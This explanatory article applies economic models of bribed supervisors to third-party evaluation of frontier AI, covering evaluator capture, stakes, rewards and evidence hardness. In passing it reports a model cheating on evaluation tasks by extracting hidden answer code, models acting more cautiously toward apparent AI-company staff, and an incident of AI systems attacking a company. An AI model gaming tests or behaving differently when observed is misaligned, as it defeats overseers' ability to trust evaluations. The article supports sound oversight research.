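# Designing Third-Party AI Evaluation to Resist Collusion and Capture

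## What is third-party AI evaluation, and how can it be corrupted?

In third-party AI evaluation, a person or organization outside the company that built an AI system examines the system or the company's claims about it. Evaluators mostly look for severe hazards, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Governments, customers, insurers and the public rely on evaluators' reports because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. But the company usually decides which outsiders evaluate it and what they see, and sometimes it pays them. Economists have studied arrangements like this since the 1980s, using models in which a supervisor monitors a firm on someone else's behalf and the firm can pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

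### What evaluators do

The most familiar job of a third-party evaluator is testing a model. After release, anyone with an account can do this. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how well publicly available models perform tasks that matter for AI research. Before release, only the developer has the model, so an outsider can test it only with the developer's consent.

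Evaluators also check tests that the developer ran. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this confirmation. An evaluator may rerun the tests, check whether they measure what they are supposed to, or examine the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, published such a review. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. The evidence rested partly on a small survey about use of the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

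A third job is to examine the company itself. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This job also includes security reviews. Some developers hire conventional security auditors, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found much less outside scrutiny of dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

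Few organisations do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated the specialised workforce at perhaps a few hundred people in January 2026. Among nonprofits, they counted 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI systems. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards. Government institutes can be larger. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources.

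METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, illustrates what an evaluation involves. METR (2026) measured the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if it excluded the cheating attempts. METR published all three estimates but said none was robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared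 to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

An evaluator with a motive to please could easily have reported only the reassuring figure of 11 hours from those data. Many readers would accept the scoring rule that produces that figure, and the report would not have to contain anything false.

### Where the developer can influence the result

Third-party AI evaluation involves three parties. The *developer* built the system. The *evaluator* tests it or checks the developer's claims. The *overseer* is whoever relies on the evaluator's report and sets the rules, such as a government or, more loosely, the public. Economists call them the agent, the supervisor and the principal. In the textbook model, the principal hires the supervisor and writes the contract, but in AI the developer has mostly done both, under privately negotiated terms that regulators and the public rarely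 see, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The developer therefore holds several of the powers that the overseer has in the economic models.

A developer's influence over an evaluation begins with the choice of evaluator. The developer can pick a lenient one, or decline to invite back one that was harsh. Because participation is largely voluntary, it can often choose not to invite any evaluator.

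The most obvious way a developer can influence an evaluator is by paying it. Even when the fee does not depend on the verdict, an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable. That incentive is stronger if the evaluator also sells the developer other services. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Similar overlaps can arise in AI, where the Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the functions of outside assessors, meaning that they lend the developer expertise or extra staff for its own testing. An organisation that does this work and also checks the developer's claims could lose business by reporting unfavourable results.

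An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, through a connection that Anthropic opened for 10 business days. METR could not have tested the model before release without that connection, and it will need access again to test the next one. Access also determines what an evaluator can find, so a developer can keep a flaw out of a report without bribery if the evaluator never has a chance to see it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access meant to resemble an employee's. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that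 evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

An evaluation's scope matters for much the same reason. METR's report on Opus 5.5 covered the model's effect on AI research. It did not try to establish whether Anthropic complied with the thresholds in its policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend). METR stated these limits, so readers can allow for them. A developer that wants a clean report benefits when the questions are narrow and readers do not notice.

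Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Late testing also means that any adverse finding threatens to delay a launch the company has already scheduled.

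After an evaluation is finished, the developer may control what the public reads. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of those 11 weeks, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. These terms offer real protection, but outsiders still cannot tell whether a given redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing to the developer.

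Finally, developers are natural employers for evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year may not want to be remembered there for stopping a launch. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves between evaluators and developers in both directions.

Some evaluations can still be useful despite these levers. Anthropic also had redaction rights over METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR still wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A developer could use these levers to pressure an evaluator, but whether it does, and whether the evaluator gives way, depends on what each stands to gain.

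### Collusion, capture and honest error

A *side payment* is anything of value that a developer gives an evaluator in return for a favourable report, such as money, future work, access or a job. *Collusion* is an agreement between developer and evaluator to mislead the overseer in return for a side payment. *Capture* is an evaluator's lasting bias towards the developer's interests, with or without an agreement.

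An evaluator that drops a finding because the developer has promised it a contract is colluding. Capture can happen without anyone lying or offering anything. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, includes an example from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In his account, the auditors get a desk and a badge, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

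A false report is also not proof of either, because evaluators make honest mistakes, and AI systems can be misjudged in unusual ways. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies. An evaluator who appears to be such an employee could therefore see better behaviour than an ordinary user would.

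A developer may also deceive an honest evaluator. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, but these might not have exposed false scores. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance with this problem in mind. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues say auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which they consider infeasible today.

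These cases look alike to the overseer, because in each one the overseer receives a report that a dangerous system is safe, but they need different remedies. More time and better methods reduce mistakes, and direct inspection of systems and records makes deception harder. These measures do little about an evaluator who knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. To address that, the overseer has to change what the evaluator gains or loses by reporting, without ruining evaluators who were merely wrong.

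### A $100 million flaw

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a new model shortly before its release and finds a serious flaw that lets users get around the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The evaluator can prove the flaw exists, and nobody outside the evaluator and the developer knows about it. If the evaluator reports it, the overseer will delay the release until the developer has fixed it. If the evaluator stays silent, the model will be released on schedule and the developer will be $100 million better off.

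That $100 million is the *stake*, the amount the developer gains if an adverse finding is suppressed, and so the most it would pay for suppression. The stake includes the revenue the developer would lose during the delay, less any costs it would save. It also includes future business lost to rivals, because customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime may not come back, and the fall in share price, which would hurt the owners and any employees who hold stock. A share price already reflects expected profits, so adding up all three in full would count some of the money twice. The $100 million is what remains after subtracting what the developer expects to lose, through lawsuits or lost trust, if the flaw comes out later.

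The stake is this large only if somebody acts on the report, which is often doubtful at present. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models. They identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, they could find no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have responded privately in some of those cases. Still, a developer that can ignore a finding has little reason to pay to suppress it. The temptation grows as evaluations gain consequences, for instance when a government makes release conditional on them.

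Audit fees are small by comparison. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. The invented stake is well over a hundred times the cost of the cheaper audit, so a developer could offer the evaluator many years' worth of fees and still profit.

Whether such an offer succeeds depends on the *evaluator's price* (*P*), the smallest side payment for which the evaluator would suppress the finding, and the stake (*S*), the amount suppression is worth to the developer. If *P* is $40 million and *S* is $100 million, any payment between the two leaves both sides better off than honest reporting would, and they have a joint gain of $60 million to divide. If *P* is instead $120 million, no such payment exists, because the developer would have to pay more than suppression is worth to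 it.

The *bribery budget withstood* is the most that the developer could spend on side payments under a given design and still be unable to buy a false report. With one evaluator, it is in effect that evaluator's price, *P*, because any smaller budget buys nothing. With several evaluators, the developer may have to pay more than one of them, so the total can differ from any individual's price. A design with a single evaluator withstands bribery when the evaluator's price is at least the stake (*P* ≥ *S*), which in the invented case is $100 million.

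## How does the standard model of a bribed supervisor work?

The comparison between an evaluator's price and the stake comes from a line of economic models that began with Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. Earlier models had two parties, a principal who wants work done and an agent who does it. Tirole put a supervisor between them, whose only job is to find out what the agent is doing. With three parties, two can work together against the third.

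### Open and hidden payments

In one of Tirole's examples, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. An engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty. The worker corresponds to the AI developer, the engineer to the evaluator and the owner to the overseer.

If the owner can see every payment among the three, the owner can easily get the truth by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the engineer reports. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and a fixed wage is also the cheapest way to hire someone who dislikes risk. The owner can tie the worker's pay to the reported faults, just as if the owner had inspected the parts.

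The flat wage fails once the worker can pay the engineer in secret. The worker earns more after a good report, and the engineer, whose wage is fixed, loses nothing by giving one, so even a very small bribe is enough. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee is in the same position if it cares only about income. The developer in the $100 million example could buy such an evaluator's silence for almost nothing. A larger fixed fee would not help unless the evaluator could lose it if it were caught lying.

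Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours, not cash. His evidence that such deals happen was thin. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and managers struggled to get reliable information from them. These findings fit the model, but they also fit ordinary loyalty among coworkers who have made no deal.

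### The reward that defeats a bribe

If a flat wage is too weak an incentive, the overseer can pay extra for bad news. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991) works out how much extra, using a model of a regulated monopoly. Congress is the overseer, and a regulatory agency investigates the firm on its behalf. The firm's costs are either low or high, and Congress cannot tell which. The agency sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing. It can show Congress the proof it finds or pretend that the search failed, but it cannot fake proof.

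A bribed agency can claim it found nothing because honest searches sometimes fail. If every search succeeded, Congress would know that an agency reporting no findings was lying. A bribed AI evaluator can make the same claim, since a competent evaluator can easily test a model for two weeks and find no serious flaw.

The firm will pay to hide only proof that its costs are low, because that proof would end the profit it makes by passing for a high-cost firm. It loses nothing if the agency reports proof that its costs are high. Congress therefore needs to reward the agency only for reporting proof of low costs, and can pay it the ordinary wage after any other report.

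How large the reward must be depends partly on how much of a side payment's value is lost in the transfer. Laffont and Tirole give several reasons for such losses: a cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, officials would rather have money than the same amount in entertainment, and a favour to the firm may offend an official's sense of public service. In the model, the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something worth one dollar, where λ (lambda) is the cost of making the transfer secretly. If *L* is the share of the firm's spending that is lost, then 1 − *L* = 1/(1 + λ).

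Let *R* be the extra amount the evaluator earns by revealing a finding instead of hiding it, and *S* the stake. The developer will spend at most *S*, and only *S* × (1 − *L*) of that reaches the evaluator. The design is therefore collusion-proof when

*R* ≥ *S* × (1 − *L*).

In the $100 million example, if nothing is lost from secret payments, the reward has to be at least $100 million. If half of every payment is lost (λ = 1), the developer's $100 million is worth only $50 million to the evaluator, so a $50 million reward is enough. In both cases, the developer would have to spend $100 million to match the reward.

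Counting on a large loss would be unwise. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) note as a weakness of this literature that most models assume a transfer cost without explaining where it comes from. In AI evaluation, some favours may lose no value in the transfer. Early access to a new model costs a developer little and can be worth a great deal to an organisation that tests new models. If access is worth *V* to the evaluator and costs the developer nothing, the developer can offer it on top of other payments, and the reward has to rise to *S* × (1 − *L*) + *V*. With half of other payments lost and access worth $5 million, the reward has to be $55 million.

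### Lowering the stake

Rewards this large are expensive, so Laffont and Tirole also let Congress weaken the firm's incentive to bribe the agency by making the firm's profit depend less on what the agency reports.

The stake in their model comes from the way Congress pays the firm. Congress wants a high-cost firm to work at cutting its costs, and has to compensate the managers for the effort. A low-cost firm can pretend to be a high-cost one, reach the same target with less effort, and keep the difference. Its gain is

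ψ(*e*) − ψ(*e* − Δ),

where *e* is the effort that Congress asks of a high-cost firm, ψ (psi) is what that effort costs the managers, and Δ (delta) is the low-cost firm's head start.

In a made-up example of the trade-off, a firm makes six units, and effort *e* lowers the cost of each unit by *e* million dollars but costs the managers *e*²/2 million dollars. The low-cost firm's starting cost is $2 million per unit lower than the high-cost firm's. If Congress asks for an effort of 6, the high-cost firm saves $36 million at a cost of $18 million, a net benefit of $18 million. The low-cost firm could meet the same target with an effort of 4, which costs its managers $8 million instead of $18 million, so it gains $10 million by hiding its type. If Congress asks for an effort of 4 instead, the net benefit falls by $2 million to $16 million, but the gain from hiding, which is the stake, falls by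 $4 million to $6 million.

Congress would weaken the firm's incentives somewhat even with an incorruptible agency, because the agency does not always find proof. The threat of bribery leads Congress to weaken them more. If the agency finds proof half the time and no money is lost in making secret payments, Laffont and Tirole's formula implies that, when setting incentives, Congress should give the low-cost firm's gain twice the weight it would have without the threat of bribery. If half of each payment is lost, the weight is one and a half times as large. The firm ends up with less profit than if bribery were impossible, and it does less to cut its costs.

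An overseer of AI could do something similar by reducing the consequences of a finding. Suppose that a serious flaw led to a limited release with extra monitoring instead of a full delay, and that this reduced the developer's loss from $100 million to $30 million. A $30 million reward would then be enough to prevent a bribe, even if side payments lost no value in transfer. However, some users would have a flawed model in the meantime. If findings had no consequences, there would be no point in commissioning the report.

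Harsher consequences make collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied auditors who report on a company's managers to its shareholders. A manager who faces a larger punishment may offer the auditor a larger bribe, so they concluded that the shareholders should not aim for maximum deterrence. A government that imposes a large fine on top of a delayed release should expect to need a better-protected evaluator.

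Restricting what officials are allowed to do can also change the stake. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989), a companion paper with almost the same title, compares a regulator that can give a firm public money with one that can only set its prices. An honest regulator does better with both powers. If the regulator may be corrupt, the better rule also depends on how much the firm can gain under each, and on how strong a reason each gives consumers to look for evidence of wrongdoing.

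In the 1988 model, an interest group hostile to the firm can make things worse instead of canceling out the firm's influence. Laffont and Tirole added environmentalists who want less production because it pollutes. Congress orders less output from a high-cost firm when it is uninformed about the firm's costs, so the environmentalists will pay the agency to hide proof that costs are high, while the firm will pay it to hide proof that they are low. Congress now has to reward the agency for reporting either finding, and the firm's profit from secrecy goes up. This result depends on production being essential. If Congress could shut the firm down, stronger environmentalists might well hurt the firm.

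### Is it ever better to tolerate collusion?

Laffont and Tirole consider only designs that prevent bribes. They show that Congress can do at least as well with such a design as with any other, a result economists call the collusion-proofness principle.

Suppose, for example, that the overseer offers a reward of only $40 million, the evaluator receives the full value of any secret payment, and the developer would pay the evaluator $60 million to hide the flaw. The overseer can foresee this, so it could instead promise that a reported flaw will not delay the release and require the developer to pay the evaluator $60 million openly. The developer and the evaluator end up with the same money as before and the model comes out on the same day, but the evaluator no longer has any reason to hide the flaw. The overseer is no worse off and learns about the flaw.

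So the principle guarantees only that tolerating bribery gains the overseer nothing it could not get with honest reports, not that the overseer can afford to have every flaw fixed. It also requires the overseer to keep a promise to ignore a flaw it knows about, which a government would find very hard. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) cites several models in which a principal cannot commit to such a promise and allowing some bribery can be the best policy.

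The principle can also fail when the overseer does not know whether an evaluator is corruptible. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, the principal has to offer every auditor the reward, including those who would have refused a bribe anyway. Allowing collusion saves that money but weakens the deterrent, because some guilty managers can bribe their auditors. Kofman and Lawarree found that allowing collusion can be the better choice, and always is when the punishment is high enough. Presumably a severe punishment deters managers even if only honest auditors trigger it.

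Suppose nine out of ten AI evaluators would report a serious flaw whatever the developer offered. A $100 million reward would go to all ten but change the behaviour of only one, so each additional honest report would take $1 billion in rewards. The evaluators keep that money, so the cost to society is the economic damage done by raising it through taxes. Laffont and Tirole put that damage at around 30 cents per dollar in the United States, or about $300 million here. If a flaw would cause less harm than that, tolerating the occasional bribe is cheaper than paying the rewards. This is probably not true of a flaw that would help somebody build a biological weapon. The argument applies only to rewards, because a penalty for lying costs the overseer little when evaluators are honest.

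### Hard and soft evidence

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can hide evidence but cannot make it up. Economists call such evidence *hard*, and call it *soft* if the supervisor can also invent it. Khalil and colleagues illustrate hard evidence with a drunk driver's blood sample, which a police officer can ignore but cannot create.

The distinction matters because a reward for bad news works only if the evaluator needs real bad news to collect it. Suppose the evidence is entirely soft, and a report of a serious flaw costs the developer $100 million. If the reward is less than $100 million, the developer and evaluator are jointly better off with a clean report, and they can split the gain. If the reward is more than $100 million, they are jointly better off reporting a flaw, so they will invent one and share the reward. At exactly $100 million, they gain nothing by colluding, but the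 evaluator can earn $100 million on its own by inventing a flaw. In all three cases, the report is the same whether or not the flaw exists.

In the factory example, Tirole concluded that the engineer is useless if the engineer can always understate the number of faulty parts and the owner learns only that the parts arrived, so the owner should not hire one. The engineer can be useful if the owner later sees some sign of the parts' true quality, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it.

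Faure-Grimaud and colleagues noted that collusion is also limited when the two colluding parties hide things from each other. In their model, a producer knows its own costs exactly, while the supervisor has only a clue about them. The clue is soft, meaning it can't be verified, and the producer knows what it is. When the supervisor proposes a joint lie, it doesn't know how much the lie is worth to the producer, so it may ask for too large a bribe and be refused, or ask for less than the producer would have paid. To keep more of the gain for itself, the supervisor passes up some lies that would have benefited the pair.

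The principal can exploit this by tying the supervisor's pay to whether the report proves right. A supervisor who reports a clue that the producer's costs are low gets a bonus if they turn out to be low and a deduction if they do not. If the supervisor does not mind risk, the principal does as well as if it had seen the clue itself. If the supervisor dislikes risk, the principal has to pay more for the supervisor to accept these terms, and so loses some of the benefit.

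In this model, the most useful supervisor is partly informed. One who knows nothing is useless, and so is one who knows everything, because a fully informed supervisor knows exactly what a lie is worth to the producer, and the two can bargain without friction and act as a single party. Taken literally, this result is a reason for caution about embedded evaluators, who may come to know almost as much as the developer does. But it assumes that the evidence is equally hard to verify however much the supervisor knows, and a main reason to give evaluators more access is that they can bring back evidence that is easier to verify.

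### How hard is the evidence about AI systems?

AI evaluations produce both hard and soft evidence. A prompt that reliably gets a model to write working attack software is close to hard evidence of a flaw, because anyone with access to the same version of the model can try it, and an evaluator cannot fabricate such a prompt for a model that always refuses. An expert's view that a model poses "low risk" is soft, because the same expert could write "moderate risk" and nobody could show that either judgment was insincere. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so there is often no agreed way to reach a verdict from the test results.

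Logs are harder to classify because it matters who could have altered them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) by the strongest tampering the records can withstand. An agent's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade. Logs kept by the agent's provider rank next, since the provider can change them but the agent cannot. Logs sealed by an outside witness rank higher because any later change would show. Records made inside secure hardware that certifies what it ran get the highest grade because the hardware also protects against fabrication when the record is made.

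This matters for collusion because a developer and an evaluator can together forge evidence that neither could forge alone. In Khalil and colleagues' blood test example, a corrupt officer can easily swap in a clean sample with the driver's help, so information that is hard for the supervisor alone becomes soft for the pair. Similarly, an evaluator could not fake a log on the developer's servers without help, but the developer could supply a clean version and the evaluator could vouch for it.

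| Evidence | Could the evaluator invent it alone? | Could the developer and evaluator invent it together? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement of overall risk | Yes | Yes |
| Log held only by the developer | No | Yes |
| Log sealed by an outside witness | No | Only before it is sealed |
| Attack that others can repeat on the same model | No | No, if the overseer can test that model |
| Score certified by secure hardware | No | No, if the hardware is sound |

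Joint forgery also makes rewards harder to design. In the model of Khalil and colleagues, the principal has to pay the supervisor for admitting that a search found nothing, since otherwise the supervisor and agent would forge good news. But that payment lets a supervisor who has genuine good news extort money from an innocent agent by threatening to withhold it. The threat is believable because the supervisor would be paid for reporting nothing. Khalil and colleagues conclude that the principal should always prevent this kind of extortion, even if it has to tolerate some bribery to do so. A bribe at least penalizes an agent who did something wrong, while extortion also penalizes agents who behaved well. AI developers would face this danger if the law required positive proof of safety before release.

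Technical measures can make some of the evidence harder to falsify. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test code and the test questions into secure hardware, running the test there, and publishing a cryptographic certificate of the result in a public registry. A cheaper method is to keep two copies of a record in different hands. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents leave behind, released the researchers' copies of 708 calls to a model, the copies stored by the model's provider, and a program that compares them byte by byte. An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so rerunning it does not always reproduce a result, but other people can re-examine a saved record.

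None of this stops an evaluator from leaving things out. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that an authentic record may cover only part of what happened. They cite an operator of verification tools that had to exclude 82 of its 3,413 public addresses because it might have read them only in part. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the tool's size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid, but a reader could still mistake the partial record for a complete one. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the observation was completed, what it was drawn from and what was excluded.

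Hard evidence can also leave room for interpretation. METR, for example, got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, depending on how it counted cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators register their methods before testing. An evaluator that had committed to a scoring rule could not choose the most convenient one afterwards.

The standard model therefore suits an AI evaluation best where the evaluator has found a specific flaw and can demonstrate it, as in the $100 million example. There, the overseer can use the reward condition directly, and probably errs on the safe side by doing so, because the model assumes that the developer and evaluator can enforce their secret deal like a legal contract. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues describe this assumption as giving an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. In practice, the parties have to rely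 on trust or a long relationship.

The bribed-supervisor model fits overall safety verdicts much less well. A test can prove that an AI model has a flaw but not that it has none, so a clean report always rests partly on the evaluator's word that it looked hard enough. Paying an evaluator $100 million for an unfavourable verdict would mostly produce more unfavourable verdicts, whether or not they were warranted. To get honest judgements, the overseer needs something to compare them with, such as another evaluator's opinion or what happens after the AI model is released.

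## How large a bribe can pay and penalties withstand?

Laffont and Tirole's condition gives the amount an evaluator must lose by hiding a finding. Part of that loss can be a forgone reward for reporting bad news, but an evaluator that lies may also lose its income, pay a fine or feel ashamed. The smallest bribe it would accept depends on all of these losses.

### The price of one evaluator

Suppose the overseer pays an evaluator *w* for its work, and the developer offers the evaluator a bribe *b* to suppress a finding. With probability *q*, the overseer later learns that the report was false, takes back *w* and collects a fine *F*. The evaluator also has moral objections to lying, so it would want a payment of *m* to deceive people even if it were sure to get away with it.

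An evaluator that reports honestly ends up with *w*. One that takes the side payment can expect *w* + *b* − *q*(*w* + *F*) − *m*. The offer is therefore worth taking only if *b* covers the evaluator's price:

*P* = *q*(*w* + *F*) + *m*.

If *w* is $10 million, *q* is 0.2, and *F* and *m* are zero, the price is $2 million. The developer in the $100 million example could pay fifty times that. Each extra dollar of pay adds only 20 cents to the price, so the overseer would have to pay the evaluator $500 million to withstand a $100 million bribe through pay alone.

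The formula assumes the evaluator keeps the side payment even if the overseer discovers it. If the overseer could confiscate the money, the required payment would rise to $2.5 million, because the evaluator would have only an 80% chance of keeping it. A job offer or early access to a model would be harder to confiscate.

The idea of using high pay to discourage corruption goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere when detection is uncertain, a solution that Jing and Riyanto (2022) quote in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. The premium has to be larger when bribes are larger or detection is less likely.

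An evaluator that can easily replace its income with other jobs has little to lose. If the overseer takes back a $10 million fee after the evaluator has done the work, the evaluator loses the full $10 million. If the overseer only withholds the next $10 million contract, which would have cost $9 million to carry out, the evaluator loses $1 million in profit, and the smallest bribe it would accept is just $200,000.

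However, an evaluator with a long career ahead has more to lose than one year's pay. Becker and Stigler counted all future salary and the pension in this loss. If an evaluator expects to earn $10 million a year more than its next-best option would pay, indefinitely, that premium is worth about $100 million today at a 10% discount rate. The evaluator would then expect to gain from accepting any bribe above $20 million, and withstanding a $100 million bribe would take a premium of $50 million a year.

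All of this depends on honest evaluators keeping their positions. If the developer awards the contracts, an honest evaluator may be the one that loses its income. When *F* and *m* are zero and the developer is more likely to drop an evaluator for an adverse report than the overseer is to catch a false one, the price is negative, meaning the evaluator would suppress the finding without being asked.

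### Why not simply raise the fine?

A larger fine can substitute for higher pay only up to the amount the evaluator can pay, a limit economists call *limited liability*. In the example, a $490 million fine would raise the price to $100 million if the evaluator could pay it. But an evaluator with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, so a larger fine adds no deterrence. With *F* capped at $5 million, the price is only $3 million.

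In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) cap the fine at the enforcer's wealth for this reason, and point out that higher wages give the enforcer more to lose. They also note that Becker and Stigler considered making enforcers post a bond, a deposit they forfeit for misconduct. A bond guarantees that the money can be collected, but a small nonprofit could not raise $490 million for one either.

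The developer usually has much more money than the evaluator, so it can pay a larger fine. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, fining the payer of a bribe deters bribery as well as fining the recipient the same amount, because the two share the gain from the deal. A $490 million fine on the developer for bribery would cut its expected gain from $100 million to $2 million, which is no more than the evaluator's price. A larger penalty for the flaw itself would instead increase the developer's stake in hiding it. Fining the developer for bribery requires proof that it took part, which a false report alone may not provide.

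Large fines can also drive away honest evaluators. Suppose an honest evaluator misses a serious flaw in one out of every 50 evaluations, a fifth of those misses are discovered, and the overseer cannot tell a miss from a lie. A $490 million fine would then cost the evaluator an average of about $2 million per evaluation if it could pay, several times Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit.

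### An organisation and its employees

A developer can bribe one employee instead of an entire organisation if that employee can bury the finding. Suppose a researcher who runs the decisive test earns $300,000 a year and would be out of comparable work for two years after being caught. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the smallest bribe the researcher would accept is $120,000 plus whatever it takes to overcome any moral objections. Paying the organisation $500 million would not change this amount unless the researcher received some of the money.

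The bribery budget that an evaluation can withstand is therefore set by the smallest total bribe that would persuade a person, or group of people, able to suppress the finding. Individuals face some penalties that organisations do not, such as prison, which does not depend on how much money they have. Many evaluators probably also have a high *m*, since people often go into AI safety because they worry about the technology. But an overseer cannot observe anyone's conscience, so it is safer to design the contract as if *m* were zero.

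### Does higher pay work in practice?

According to the formula, raising the detection probability by half has the same effect as raising pay by half. Jing and Riyanto tested both changes in a laboratory game with 198 students in Singapore. One player could take an illegal gain and offer a second player, the monitor, a bribe for a clean report. If the computer exposed a false report, the monitor lost their wage. The monitor's wage varied at random, and the other player knew only the odds of each wage.

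When the chance of exposure started at 50%, raising it to 75% significantly reduced corruption. Raising the average wage by half also reduced it significantly, but by less. When the chance started at 25%, neither change had a significant effect, and corruption was somewhat more common with the higher wage. The students earned about 14 Singapore dollars each, so the game may not be a good guide to organisations handling millions. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that high pay can deter corruption when detection is weak, which is when an overseer of AI would most want it to.

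The players did not behave as a model of pure self-interest predicts. With a 50% chance of exposure, committing the crime and paying the bribe was profitable on average, yet players did so only 60% of the time. Conscience or a dislike of risk could explain this. When the chance of exposure rose to 75%, the crime lost money on average, but players still committed it 48% of the time. A contract that makes bribery unprofitable on average may therefore not stop all of it.

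### Paying for findings

A reward raises the price more efficiently than a wage. If the evaluator receives *r* for a verified adverse finding, its price becomes

*P* = *r* + *q*(*w* + *F*) + *m*.

An evaluator that hides a finding gives up the reward whether or not the overseer learns of the lie, so the reward is not multiplied by *q*. In the example, a reward of $98 million brings the price to $100 million. The overseer pays the reward only when there is a finding. If one evaluation in ten turned up a serious flaw, the reward would cost an average of $9.8 million per evaluation, compared with $490 million in extra pay.

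| Change to the example contract | Amount needed to withstand $100 million | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | $490 million more | Every evaluator receives it, including honest ones |
| Fine on the evaluator | $490 million | The evaluator cannot pay it |
| Fine on the developer for bribery | $490 million | The overseer has to prove the developer's part |
| Reward for a verified finding | $98 million | The evaluator may invent findings or extort money |

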